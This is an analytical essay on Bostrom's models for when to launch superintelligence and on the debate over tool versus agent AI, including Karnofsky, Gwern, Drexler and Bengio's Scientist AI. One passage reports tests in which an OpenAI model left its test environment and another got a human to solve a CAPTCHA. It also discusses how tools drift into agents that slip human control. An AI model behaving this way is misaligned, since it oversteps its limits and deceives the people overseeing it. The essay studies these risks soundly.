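About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing. If a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, a year's delay in building it would lead to tens of millions of preventable deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) uses mathematical models to weigh those deaths against the chance that building it kills everybody. He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, then adds complications one at a time.

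Some opponents of superintelligence, including Yampolskiy, have compared building it to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks risky surgery is a better comparison. He imagines a patient with severe heart disease who can expect to live several more months without a bypass. The patient might die on the operating table, but a successful operation would bring many more years in better health. Waiting might allow a more skilful surgeon to operate, but the patient might die in the meantime. Bostrom argues that forgoing superintelligence isn't safe either, because everyone alive today will die without it.

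He's right about that, but the comparison with surgery misleads in another way. In Bostrom's models, a failed launch of superintelligence kills everyone and rules out any later generations, whereas a failed operation kills one patient, whose children live on.

### Launching now or never

In the first model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives people 1,400 more years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once.

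Launching with a risk p of universal death therefore gives (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years of life, against 40 for never launching. Launching gives more expected years whenever p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom also considers a much less optimistic case, in which success raises the remaining 40 years only to 60, and the limit falls to 33%. Which case is closer to the truth depends partly on whether a lack of intelligence is what holds medicine back, which a later section discusses.

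The 97% figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is easy to misread as a risk worth taking. Bostrom also posted the paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and a reader there pointed out a footnote that allows the risk to stand for the share of the population that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. The same calculation would then favour killing almost 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy goes up, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. That's a fair reply, but it also means that the 97% figure does little to show whether the risk is worth taking, because a few enormously long lives can make up for a great many short ones in an average.

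The model also assumes that everyone would get the treatments and that death is the worst that could happen. Other readers questioned both assumptions. One suggested that only billionaires might get the 1,400 years, and another thought that a nearly aligned superintelligence could leave most people in permanent servitude.

### Waiting while the risk falls

In Bostrom's second model, people can delay the launch while safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by the same percentage every year. The model's mortality hazard, or the chance of dying in a given year, is 1/40 before a launch (m₀) and 1/1,400 after a successful one (m₁).

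Each year of waiting has a cost, because a fraction m₀ of people die before the launch and miss the long lives they might have had. It also has a benefit, because the launch becomes a little less likely to kill everyone else. Taking 10% off a large risk saves a lot of lives, while taking 10% off a small one saves few, so eventually the cost overtakes the benefit. That happens when the risk has fallen to:

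(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here r is the rate at which the risk falls, expressed as a continuous rate. For a fall of 10% a year, r is about 0.105. Bostrom gives the same rule in his appendix as a formula for the waiting time, where p₀ is the risk at the start:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the first formula is when the risk reaches 18.6%, which takes 9.4 years by the second formula. (Treating 10% as the continuous rate gives 19.4% and 9.5 years.) About 21% of the people alive at the start would die of ordinary causes during the wait. Even so, each person's chance of living to see a successful launch would be about 64%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch.

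Extending life after a successful launch beyond 1,400 years barely changes the best wait. If people never died after that, the best wait would be 9.1 years instead of 9.4. The formula doesn't support one reader's objection that a million-year lifespan would make it best to launch immediately in nearly every case. A much smaller gain does change the answer, because if success gave people only 60 years, the best wait would be about 19.5 years.

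The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for a range of cases, with one entry corrected. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the printed figure is 14.3 years, but a reader who rebuilt the model noticed that the formula gives 31.4.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Now | Now | Now | Now | Never |
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 31.4 years | 35.5 years |
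| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |

Very fast and very slow progress in safety research both favour an early launch. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, people die during a wait that barely lowers the risk. The longest waits are justified when the starting risk is high and progress is slow but real.

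The only "never" in the table is for a 99% risk that research cannot reduce. Waiting then achieves nothing, so the choice is again between now and never, and 99% is above the 97% limit. This is almost exactly Yampolskiy's position. Someone who shares his premises can use Bostrom's model to justify a permanent ban, even though the model counts only the lifespans of people alive today. Yudkowsky and Soares want a long delay rather than a permanent ban, which matches the long waits on the right of the table.

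Most of the disagreement is therefore about two numbers that nobody has measured, the starting risk and the speed of safety progress. The speed of progress may be harder to estimate, because that requires knowing how much today's research reduces the danger from a system that doesn't exist.

### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next considers that people may care less about benefits in the distant future. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The expected 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33, while the expected 40 years shrink to about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the life people already expect, so it justifies much less risk.

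He then supposes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good as life now, which makes people even more willing to gamble. Finally, he adds some aversion to risk because, he says, few people would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant dying immediately.

The table adds these assumptions in turn. The waiting times come from Bostrom's tables, and the limits follow from his formulas.

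| Assumptions | Highest risk worth taking if the choice is now or never | Best wait if a 50% risk falls by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 9.4 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years |
| And life twice as good afterwards | 72% | 6.7 years |
| And moderate risk aversion | 61% | 8.4 years |

The waiting times change by only a few years, which supports Bostrom's claim that his broad result is robust. The limit changes much more. With a 3% discount rate and no hope of safety progress, anyone who puts the risk at 50% should never launch. Discounting also produces some very long waits. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 93 years, which is hardly different from never for the people whose interests the model counts, since nearly everyone alive today would be dead by then.

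Bostrom takes his degree of risk aversion from studies of how people value extra years of life, but it's fairly mild. It implies that a person would accept a coin toss between immediate death and a little more than two and a half times as much life (after discounting), which many people would refuse. With that degree of risk aversion, the best launch time in the table's last row still carries about a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

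More caution might change the results of these models a good deal. Bostrom cites a 2024 model in which Jones calculates how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra benefits lose their value.

### A short pause once AGI exists

In the models so far, superintelligence could be launched today and safety research always progresses at the same rate. Bostrom drops both assumptions by separating the years before anyone can build AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely.

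He expects research to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers could then test the real system, and perhaps use it to help with the work, instead of studying weaker systems and guessing which lessons will carry over. In his standard scenario, the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then by 25% a year for a year. The rate then drops to 5% or 10% a year for five years and 2% a year after that, because researchers have already solved the easier problems.

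With AGI five years away, a 50% starting risk and 5% yearly progress until then, the best pause lasts 1.3 years, ending when the two fast periods do. If people can also choose how quickly to reach AGI, they do best to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

This advice depends heavily on the burst of progress, which is an assumption. Studying a finished AGI would surely teach researchers something, but they would have to keep it contained in the meantime. If Yampolskiy is right that the first dangerous failure will come during testing, Bostrom's pause would begin too late. A company would also need a large enough lead to pause, and Bostrom says the leaders are only a few months ahead. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore probably require an agreement among rivals.

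In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the AGI is when it arrives, and periodic safety tests provide clues. The best plan is to launch early if the tests keep going well and wait longer if they don't. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results make further delay less worthwhile. This rule resembles a conditional prohibition more than a pause with a fixed end date, although its safety standard is much weaker than the one in the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence.

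### Where medical tools enter the model

Narrower AI tools can affect the decision by lowering m₀. If they help doctors treat cancer or slow ageing, fewer people die each year without superintelligence, so fewer lives are lost by waiting. The next table shows the effect of ordinary medicine raising average remaining life from 40 years to 50, or to 80, which halves mortality.

| | 40 years left | 50 years left | 80 years left |
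|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk worth taking, now or never | 97.1% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| The same limit with a 3% discount rate | 44% | 39% | 28% |
| Risk at which to launch, if it falls by 10% a year | 18.6% | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| Best wait from a starting risk of 50% | 9.4 years | 11.2 years | 15.3 years |

Even halving mortality hardly changes the first row, because 80 years is still tiny beside 1,400. Someone looking only at the 97% limit could conclude that better medicine makes no difference to the case for superintelligence. But that limit applies only when the choice is now or never. If waiting makes a launch safer, halving mortality adds about six years to the best wait and cuts the risk at launch almost in half. (With 10% as the continuous rate, the wait is 15.6 years.)

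In the extreme case, narrower tools would provide the whole 1,400 years by themselves. Superintelligence would then add nothing to lifespan, and in a model that counts only lifespan, no risk would be worth taking to build it.

Bostrom runs a version of this test, in which mortality drops to 1/1,400 as soon as AGI becomes possible but before anyone launches it. If AGI is available at the start, with a starting risk of 50% and a discount rate of 3%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. If the starting risk is 95%, it grows from 6.3 years to 24.7, and it reaches 41.2 years if the discount rate is also lowered to 1.5%. Bostrom calls the change at the 3% rate not dramatic, but a pause about four or five times as long is a substantial concession to people who want to wait.

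In his tables, the pause still ends, partly because he assumes that a successful launch would make life better as well as longer. He says the better quality of life could justify launching eventually even if people stopped dying altogether.

People could change their plans as soon as they expected mortality to fall. Bostrom imagines that everyone becomes confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, because the first five years would carry the normal risk of death and the next 45 only a tenth of it. The total risk would be about the same as that of waiting nine and a half years at today's death rates.

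One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that Bostrom never asks how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence. Bostrom divides safety research into several phases and tries eight scenarios for it, but he gives medical progress only a few paragraphs and a test of what would happen if it came. His main tables leave it out, which amounts to assuming that ordinary medicine won't improve much. The objection is strong because, by Bostrom's own account, even a firm expectation of a breakthrough would justify waiting longer.

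Bostrom gives reasons for doubting that mortality will fall quickly. New treatments have to pass clinical trials, then take time to reach enough people to affect global death rates. He also thinks that specialised AI could increase deaths by helping people make biological weapons. In the comments, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait, and said that AI short of full superintelligence might speed up that progress, but he didn't say how likely this was. Without a probability, his models can show how much narrower tools would matter if they worked, but not whether the tools remove the need to hurry.

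### Whose interests count

All of these results assume a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist regardless of the decision. Bostrom adopts this view deliberately and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work.

Even people alive today would want different dates. In the example with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years, while someone with ten years left should want to wait only about four months. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor therefore have the most to gain from an early launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the date forward. The opposite follows if dying before about 70 is a tragedy but living far beyond it adds little, because the young would then have much more to lose. Bostrom rejects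 this view, arguing that old age seems less worth having mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with it.

Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might follow. In 2013 he estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point was worth at least 100 million human lives. About 62 million people die each year, so on that estimate such a reduction would justify a delay of more than a year and a half.

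The answer changes so much because, if the aim is for humanity to survive, the main danger in the formula is that something else, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation during the wait. An individual's chance of dying in that time matters little. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe is one in a thousand each year. If the risk from launching superintelligence starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 38 years, when that risk is just below 1%.

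People can reach a similar result without caring equally about all possible generations. One LessWrong reader reworked the model for people who would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the recommended wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, while the risk at launch fell from about 19% to about 6%. That seems a small sacrifice for a large gain in safety, and it's the most damaging result for Bostrom's short waiting times.

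In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström attacks Bostrom's whole approach. He calls the passage that limits the paper to people alive today a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour rushing ahead and then deny that they are recommendations. He also argues that Bostrom measures people's well-being and largely ignores what they want. He thinks most people would reject the whole idea rather than name a percentage if asked what risk of being killed by AI in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He proposes that a solid majority of the world's population must consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and finds it shocking that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

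Häggström is right that the calculation could be correct and still give nobody the authority to act on it. He's less fair about the recommendations, since Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions" and lists many considerations he left out. But Bostrom also ends with a slogan about moving quickly, which readers are more likely to remember than these caveats.

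Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a count of good-quality years leaves out people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He sees it as one of several ethical theories that should each be given some weight in a "moral parliament", and thinks it's worth working out what each of them implies. He agreed that concern for children favours a later launch, but added that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier one.

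Another critic called the view sociopathic as a basis for public decisions, and pointed out that governments plan for nuclear waste that will outlast everyone alive. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future, and often leave the next generation in debt. Governments do both, and most people seem to care about future generations to some extent, though much less than about themselves and their families. The reworked model matters so much because it needs only this modest concern for the future.

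Bostrom's side also has a serious argument. One commenter who favours faster development said that if we give full weight to the 10²³ or more people who might one day live, the billions alive now become negligible by comparison. It would be hard to tell a dying patient that her life barely counts beside people who may never exist. But we can reject that conclusion and still give future people some weight.

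Bostrom also said in the comments that if people could somehow become safe, individually and collectively, the person-affecting view would favour moving much more slowly and cautiously. His case for speed therefore depends on how dangerous ordinary life remains.

### A slowdown of about a decade

For some people, timing matters more than anything else. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group stresses that this is what it thinks should happen, not a forecast.

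Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, says in Axios's *First look* (2026) that delay would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence and solve the problems it brings. The two governments would verify each other's compliance, and companies would be open about everything except the trained models. Several companies in different countries would move slowly towards superintelligence instead of racing in secret.

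The delay is close to the 9.4 years in the worked example, so a person who counts only people alive today could support this plan. Someone who started with a 50% risk and expected it to fall by 10% a year would choose almost the same date. But Bostrom would hurry to AGI and then pause for months or a few years, whereas the AI Futures Project wants a slow approach over many years. They differ largely because he assumes that safety research will speed up sharply once AGI exists.

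Bostrom also worries about how real governments would carry out a slowdown. One country might cheat, or an exemption for national security might push the work into the military. Better chips and algorithms could accumulate during the slowdown and make progress more explosive when the restrictions ended. A temporary halt might also become permanent. But he thinks the United States and China might manage a limited agreement to suspend large training runs for a set period.

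Other critics think a decade is too short. *AI 2040* also sketches a "Plan S", which would gain more than 25 years, and one of its authors said in the online discussion that it might be better than the main plan. A commenter wanted to use the extra time to raise human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do next. The author doubted that most of the population could benefit from this even within 60 years. Another commenter feared that researchers would find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware while governments were watching the big data centres, and wanted to restrict the publication of new methods too. Defenders of the plan replied that it already includes serious efforts to slow research on algorithms.

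The slowdown wouldn't halt the use of AI. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the economy still grows extremely rapidly in the scenario, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers". With so few people in work, gradual disempowerment would remain a worry.

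The slowdown could also let medicine keep improving. At today's rate, about 620 million people will die in a decade. No technology could save all of them, and even a superintelligence that arrived tomorrow would be too late for some, because treatments take time to test and deliver. But if AI systems well short of superintelligence can do much of the medical work during the slowdown, fewer lives will be lost by waiting and the plan will be easier to defend.

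## The case for narrower tools, and whether a powerful tool stays a tool

People who oppose building superintelligence usually still want AI. They argue that researchers can help patients by answering specific questions, such as which molecule will block a certain protein, with systems that lack the breadth or independence that would make a superintelligence dangerous. Anthony Aguirre makes this case in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He says better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because the world already has nuclear physicists. It also has biologists and chemists, who would benefit greatly from better tools.

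Several well-known designs for a safer alternative to superintelligence are just as broad and rely only on passivity to be safe. Much of the dispute since 2012 has been about whether a passive system would stay passive.

### Aguirre's three overlapping properties

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (March 2025 version) sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre worries least about systems that are strong in only one. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but can only bid. A small language model is general enough to discuss any subject, but it doesn't do so very well and takes no action. AlphaGo is superb at Go but does nothing else. Systems that combine two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and he thinks they need major efforts to manage. An example would be an "oracle" that answered questions on every subject better than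 any expert but never acted. He would forbid development only of systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the most capable people.

A tool can still do harm under this scheme. In Aguirre's comparison, a chainsaw and a pet tiger can both maim their owners, but only the tiger might decide to do so.

He would allow many kinds of system, including passive oracles, narrow systems however skilled, and general systems that are about as good as people but no better. He would also allow composite systems, in which several AI components and some ordinary software work together while people monitor what passes between them. No component would come close to AGI, though the whole would be both highly general and highly capable. This looks like the least secure part of the scheme, because such a composite already has two of the three properties in full, and a short program that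 started each step without waiting for a person would add the third, autonomy.

Aguirre answers that people must have "meaningful" control, which he explains in *Engineering the future*. They should make the important decisions themselves, and any system that acts alone should come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. The best guarantee would be a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always shut the system down. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs. He hopes AI will help programmers do the same for the software around an AI model, and perhaps for the model itself.

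A proof only covers what people thought to specify. For decades, cryptographers have seen people break systems that had been proved secure, often because the definition of "secure" was wrong. Even with a proof that an AI's off switch works, people would still have to judge when to use it.

Aguirre concedes that cures will take longer without AGI and calls this a real loss. He thinks the delay is worth it because people can always build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits. But almost everyone will benefit only if the wait is short or the tools themselves save a lot of lives. In Bostrom's example of a 9.4-year wait, about a fifth of the people alive at the start die before the launch, and over several decades most of them would.

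Aguirre judged tools "probably" manageable as long as they stayed about as powerful as the leading systems of early 2025, when people still directed most of what AI did. Organisations now increasingly run the best models as agents, so enforcing that limit could mean withdrawing products that customers already use. In September 2026 he offered wording for a legal rule, which a later section examines. *Keep the Future Human* leaves open a deliberate choice, by humanity as a whole, to build more powerful systems after the science and the institutions have caught up.

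### Medical research without smarter-than-human AI

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that smarter-than-human AI could cure diseases much faster and that, if it were safe, delaying it would mean more deaths. But they expect it to kill everyone, including the sick, so they think a dying person has better odds with other options. They argue that gene therapy and cancer vaccines are promising, that researchers have barely begun to use them, and that narrowly focused AI can speed up that work. For people who will die too soon to benefit, they recommend brain preservation, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

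These suggestions differ greatly in quality. Gene therapies and vaccines are established medicine, and using AI to help design them is a modest extension of what laboratories already do. But nobody has revived a preserved human brain. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI able to offer immortality could almost surely restore a well-preserved one, but that only helps if somebody eventually builds such an AI. Brain preservation therefore makes sense for people who, like them, want superintelligence later, but it offers much less to a patient under a permanent ban.

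Yudkowsky and Soares add a warning to stay well away from anything that might bring superintelligence even "incrementally" closer. This is far stricter than Aguirre's scheme, which would permit general systems at human level. It's also hard to apply, because narrow and general AI use the same chips and training methods, and often the same staff. AlphaFold, for example, came from DeepMind, whose stated mission, as *Keep the Future Human* notes, is to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Taken literally, the warning would rule out much of the narrow AI that Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. A more workable reading is that developers of medical AI should avoid adding skills their task doesn't need, such as persuading people or writing software for new AI systems.

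### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky brought the idea of an AI that only advises into this debate in 2012. He helped run GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and was explaining why it wouldn't recommend Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). The institute hoped to build a powerful agent with a goal that was good for humanity. Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the plan, because nobody could test it before switching the agent on. He proposed building an AI that would give people advice instead of acting as an agent.

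His model was Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them and displays the best one. The driver can take it or ignore it, and the software has no reason to trick anybody. Written as instructions, both kinds of system begin in the same way:

1. Work out which action would do most to achieve a stated aim, given a fixed body of data.
2. If the system is a tool, explain that action to the user, along with its likely effects and the alternatives. If it is an agent, carry the action out.

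As long as programmers can separate the two steps, they can choose which version of the second one to write.

Karnofsky had in mind an AGI running in "tool mode", not a narrow AI. It would be competent at everything but take no action itself. He expected this to be the normal form of AGI, because nearly all the software he knew worked that way. If it lacked data, it could recommend collecting some. If people used it to improve itself, they could have the process stop after a set number of rounds. He accepted that someone racing for power might build an agent anyway, and said the remedy was security measures to prevent people from launching one. Much of the job of preventing harm would then fall to law enforcement rather than programmers.

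Yudkowsky replied about a month later. He conceded that an advisory system might be the best plan, but thought that "work out which action" hid nearly all the difficulty. Karnofsky had once sketched that step as a loop that tries every possible action and keeps the best. Even a route planner can't check every route, and for a problem like curing a disease there are endless possible plans, so the program has to be inventive about where it looks.

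Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, which took about 30 years of mathematics and purpose-built software before anyone could solve every position in at most 20 moves. An adviser that could beat the best human efforts on such a puzzle would have to do original research and write new programs before it gave any advice. So a tool that only displays plans may contain a planner as powerful as any agent's.

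Explaining the plan is hard too. A full explanation of why the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move would have been a tree of billions of positions. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure a cancer, no biologist can confirm that it will work by reading the sequence. The user has to take the recommendation on trust, which is a problem because a tool is supposed to leave the decision to the user.

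Medicine is a relatively favourable case because people can test an answer they don't understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Researchers can make a proposed protein, try it on cells and then on animals, and run a clinical trial. Nobody can run a trial of a military strategy or an economic plan for a whole country, so the same tool would be harder to check in those fields.

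Telling the system to make its advice clear and accurate creates a further problem, which Yudkowsky illustrated with an example from a commenter. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of his disease. The system tells him, with 99.999% confidence, that he will soon die of it whatever he does, and he kills himself. This outcome meets his request because the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. The system can give such advice without malice if its scoring rule counts the effect of the advice on the person who reads it.

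Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests a way round this. Developers could score an adviser on how well it forecasts what would happen if the client took each option, and give it no credit for which option the client picks. Steering the client would then not raise its score. He admits that competition works against the fix, because companies will be tempted to sell whatever advice customers like best.

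Later events have partly supported both sides. Yudkowsky had pointed out that much software acts without waiting for human approval, from factory robots to a car's stability control, and that people notice the advisory kind because it communicates with them. The first AI systems with broad knowledge were chatbots that answered when someone typed, much as Karnofsky had pictured, but companies then began turning them into agents.

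### How a tool becomes an agent

A programmer can turn a model that only predicts text into an agent with very little work. The programmer gives the model a goal and asks what a competent person would do next. A second program carries out that step, adds the result to the text and asks again. The model still only predicts text, but the model and the second program together pursue a goal over many steps. Programmers were already connecting OpenAI's GPT-3 to a computer's command line in 2020.

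A tool may itself recommend that its owner put it in charge. *Tools want to become agents* considers a system that must find the best plan using whatever its owner has, including money, energy and influence. The AI may be the most capable of these resources, so the best plan could be to put it in charge. This follows from asking for the best plan and counting the AI among the resources, so the system doesn't have to want anything, despite the paper's title. The owner can refuse, but will then have to accept a worse plan and will face the same choice next time.

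Yudkowsky and Soares go further in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, where they say that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, whether or not anyone wants an agent. They cite a test in which OpenAI's o1 model got out of its test environment to repair a broken exercise, and another in which an OpenAI model devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA. These cases give good reason to doubt that a general model will stay docile when it has a hard task and access to other software, but they are weak evidence about a protein model, which lacks both the breadth to devise such a workaround and the means to carry it out.

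### Why buyers pay for agents

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, makes the fullest argument that tools lose out to agents, on both economic and technical grounds.

The economic half of Gwern's argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up all the others. If a human supervisor accounts for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, improving the software can at most double the system's speed. A rival firm that removes the supervisor doesn't have this limit. Human supervisors may also stop adding anything. Chess players once did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested, but from around 2007 they increasingly lost because of their own mistakes, including misclicks. Gwern also cites signs that American drone operators were under so much pressure that their approval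 was becoming a formality. On this view, customers would rather have an AI do a task than tell them how to do it.

Amdahl's law leads to a different conclusion in much of medicine, where removing people would save little time. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop and human decisions account for 5% of that time (an invented figure, but the conclusion isn't sensitive to it). Removing people from those decisions would save at most six months, because the rest of the time is spent making compounds, recruiting patients and waiting to see how the drug affects them. The pressure to remove people should be much stronger in the early stages, where software might propose and test thousands of molecules in a week, than in trials.

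The technical half of Gwern's argument is that acting makes a system smarter. For example, a system might be looking for the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, somewhere between 0 and 100 milligrams. A passive system learns from doses other people happened to test, and might need about a hundred results to find the threshold to within a milligram. A system that chooses its own tests can try 50 first, then 25 or 75, halving the range each time, and needs only about seven. Gwern cites theoretical results showing that, in simple problems, the number of examples needed can grow with the logarithm of the precision instead of in proportion to it.

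AlphaGo is his most striking example. It learned to play at a professional level by predicting the moves in records of human games. To become superhuman, it had to play against itself and explore positions that no human game contained. He also argues, more abstractly, that an agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. He notes, though, that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

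This argument has two weaknesses. First, "action" in Gwern's essay ranges from deciding which part of a picture to examine more closely to controlling a drone, and a developer can get many of the benefits of the first without allowing the second. Second, much of the ability of today's general models came from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is a very passive way to learn. Gwern replies that people wrote the text while pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it also learns to imitate agents, as GPT-3 did surprisingly well.

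Gwern's argument is about whether AI will stay passive, and an AI that acts can still be narrow. AlphaGo became superhuman by acting, but only on a Go board, and Aguirre puts it among the least worrying systems. The same could be true of a system that chose and ran its own experiments on a fixed set of chemicals in a locked laboratory. If Gwern is right, supporters of narrower AI may have to promise a narrow agent instead of a tool.

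### Drexler's alternative of many bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job. He thinks this is the most likely arrangement, and that the choice between a tool and an agent leaves it out. A system can have deep knowledge without having an open-ended goal. In Drexler's main example, a translation system could benefit from knowing more history, chemistry and psychology than any human, but its job would still be to turn one text into another.

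One of the services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover every task. No single system would have to improve itself, and Drexler sees little reason for anyone to build one that did. He also argues that if developers optimise a component hard to do one job efficiently, the process will remove any effort it spends on something else. He therefore expects the components to have no spare capacity for planning world domination.

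Soares describes a scenario in which someone tells a superintelligence to cure cancer and it steals resources, covers the land in robotic laboratories or kidnaps people to experiment on. Drexler replies that no sensible developer would treat curing cancer as a single task. The work includes modelling cells, running experiments, comparing proposals and allocating money, and different systems could do different parts. People would stay in charge of spending, tests on living subjects and treatment, as laws and institutional rules already tend to require.

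He accepts Gwern's point about speed in fields such as missile defence and trading, where a slow decision may be useless. For larger decisions, he thinks people have enough time and little reason to give up control, since an AI that can make an excellent decision can also list excellent options. But people who can't judge the options gain little control by choosing among them, and the example of the drone operators shows what may happen when people are given such lists too often.

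Soares has raised a harder objection to Drexler. Either the separate services lack whatever makes general intelligence so powerful, in which case they can't do what superintelligence could, or one of them has it, and that service brings back the whole problem of control. The service most likely to have it is the one that makes the plans. The strength of this objection depends on whether people can build great skill in one area without also producing general ability, which the experiments in the next section are meant to test.

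Drexler says there is "no bright line" between the safe services he proposes and dangerous agents, and that the services would make such agents easier to build. Because so many people dream of AGI, he expects someone to build it unless others actively prevent it.

His more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, keeps the design and claims that the industry has moved towards it, since developers now combine several models into larger systems and most products sold as agents carry out set tasks. He describes intelligence as a resource rather than an entity. He would organise very ambitious work the way a space agency does. Competing systems would draft plans and criticise one another's, people would choose among them, and specialised systems would carry out the parts within fixed budgets. No component would need to be completely trustworthy, because others would check for its mistakes.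 Drexler still lists deception and misuse among the real risks, but regards them as problems for engineers and governments rather than consequences of intelligence itself.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says in *Import AI 441* (2026) that Drexler realised before ChatGPT that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services rather than as one mysterious agent. That seems about half right. Companies do sell AI as a service, and customers mostly set it bounded tasks. But Drexler expected much more specialisation. The services rest on a few very general models, because adapting one to a new job is often easier than building a specialist model.

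His proposal also doesn't really avoid superintelligence. A collection of services that outperformed people at nearly everything would meet most definitions of it. Spreading the intelligence over many parts may reassure someone who fears a rogue agent, but it shouldn't reassure Nielsen, who worries that anybody could order a recipe for ruin.

### Scientist AI, which is general but has no goals

The best-known recent design of this kind is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true. A cancer researcher might ask how probable it is that a compound will shrink a tumour, given the results so far. The system would give a probability and the reasons for it, and the researcher would decide what to do next.

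*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains the safety argument through three "pillars" of agency: intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (the ways a system can affect the world). An agent is dangerous only if it has all three. Scientist AI would have intelligence, but its designers would give it no goals and sharply limit what it could do besides answer questions. Users could also question each answer to see how the system reached it.

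Scientist AI could cover every subject, whereas AlphaFold, a special-purpose system, is safe largely because it covers only molecules. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, says that understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can exist without any preference about how the world turns out. In Aguirre's terms, Scientist AI would have full generality and intelligence but no autonomy. A law that restricted AI by breadth or skill would therefore apply to it. Unless someone prevented it, Scientist AI could also answer a question about making a pathogen more infectious as readily as one about a cure.

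An ordinary chatbot learns to produce what a person would write, and people are often wrong or insincere. To make the system honest, Bengio's design separates what people say from what is true, so that a user can ask what is true. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio says that the system might fail to reveal something but wouldn't lie, and that its confident answers would deserve trust. He also argues that a predictor is very unlikely to become an agent by accident, because agents make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors.

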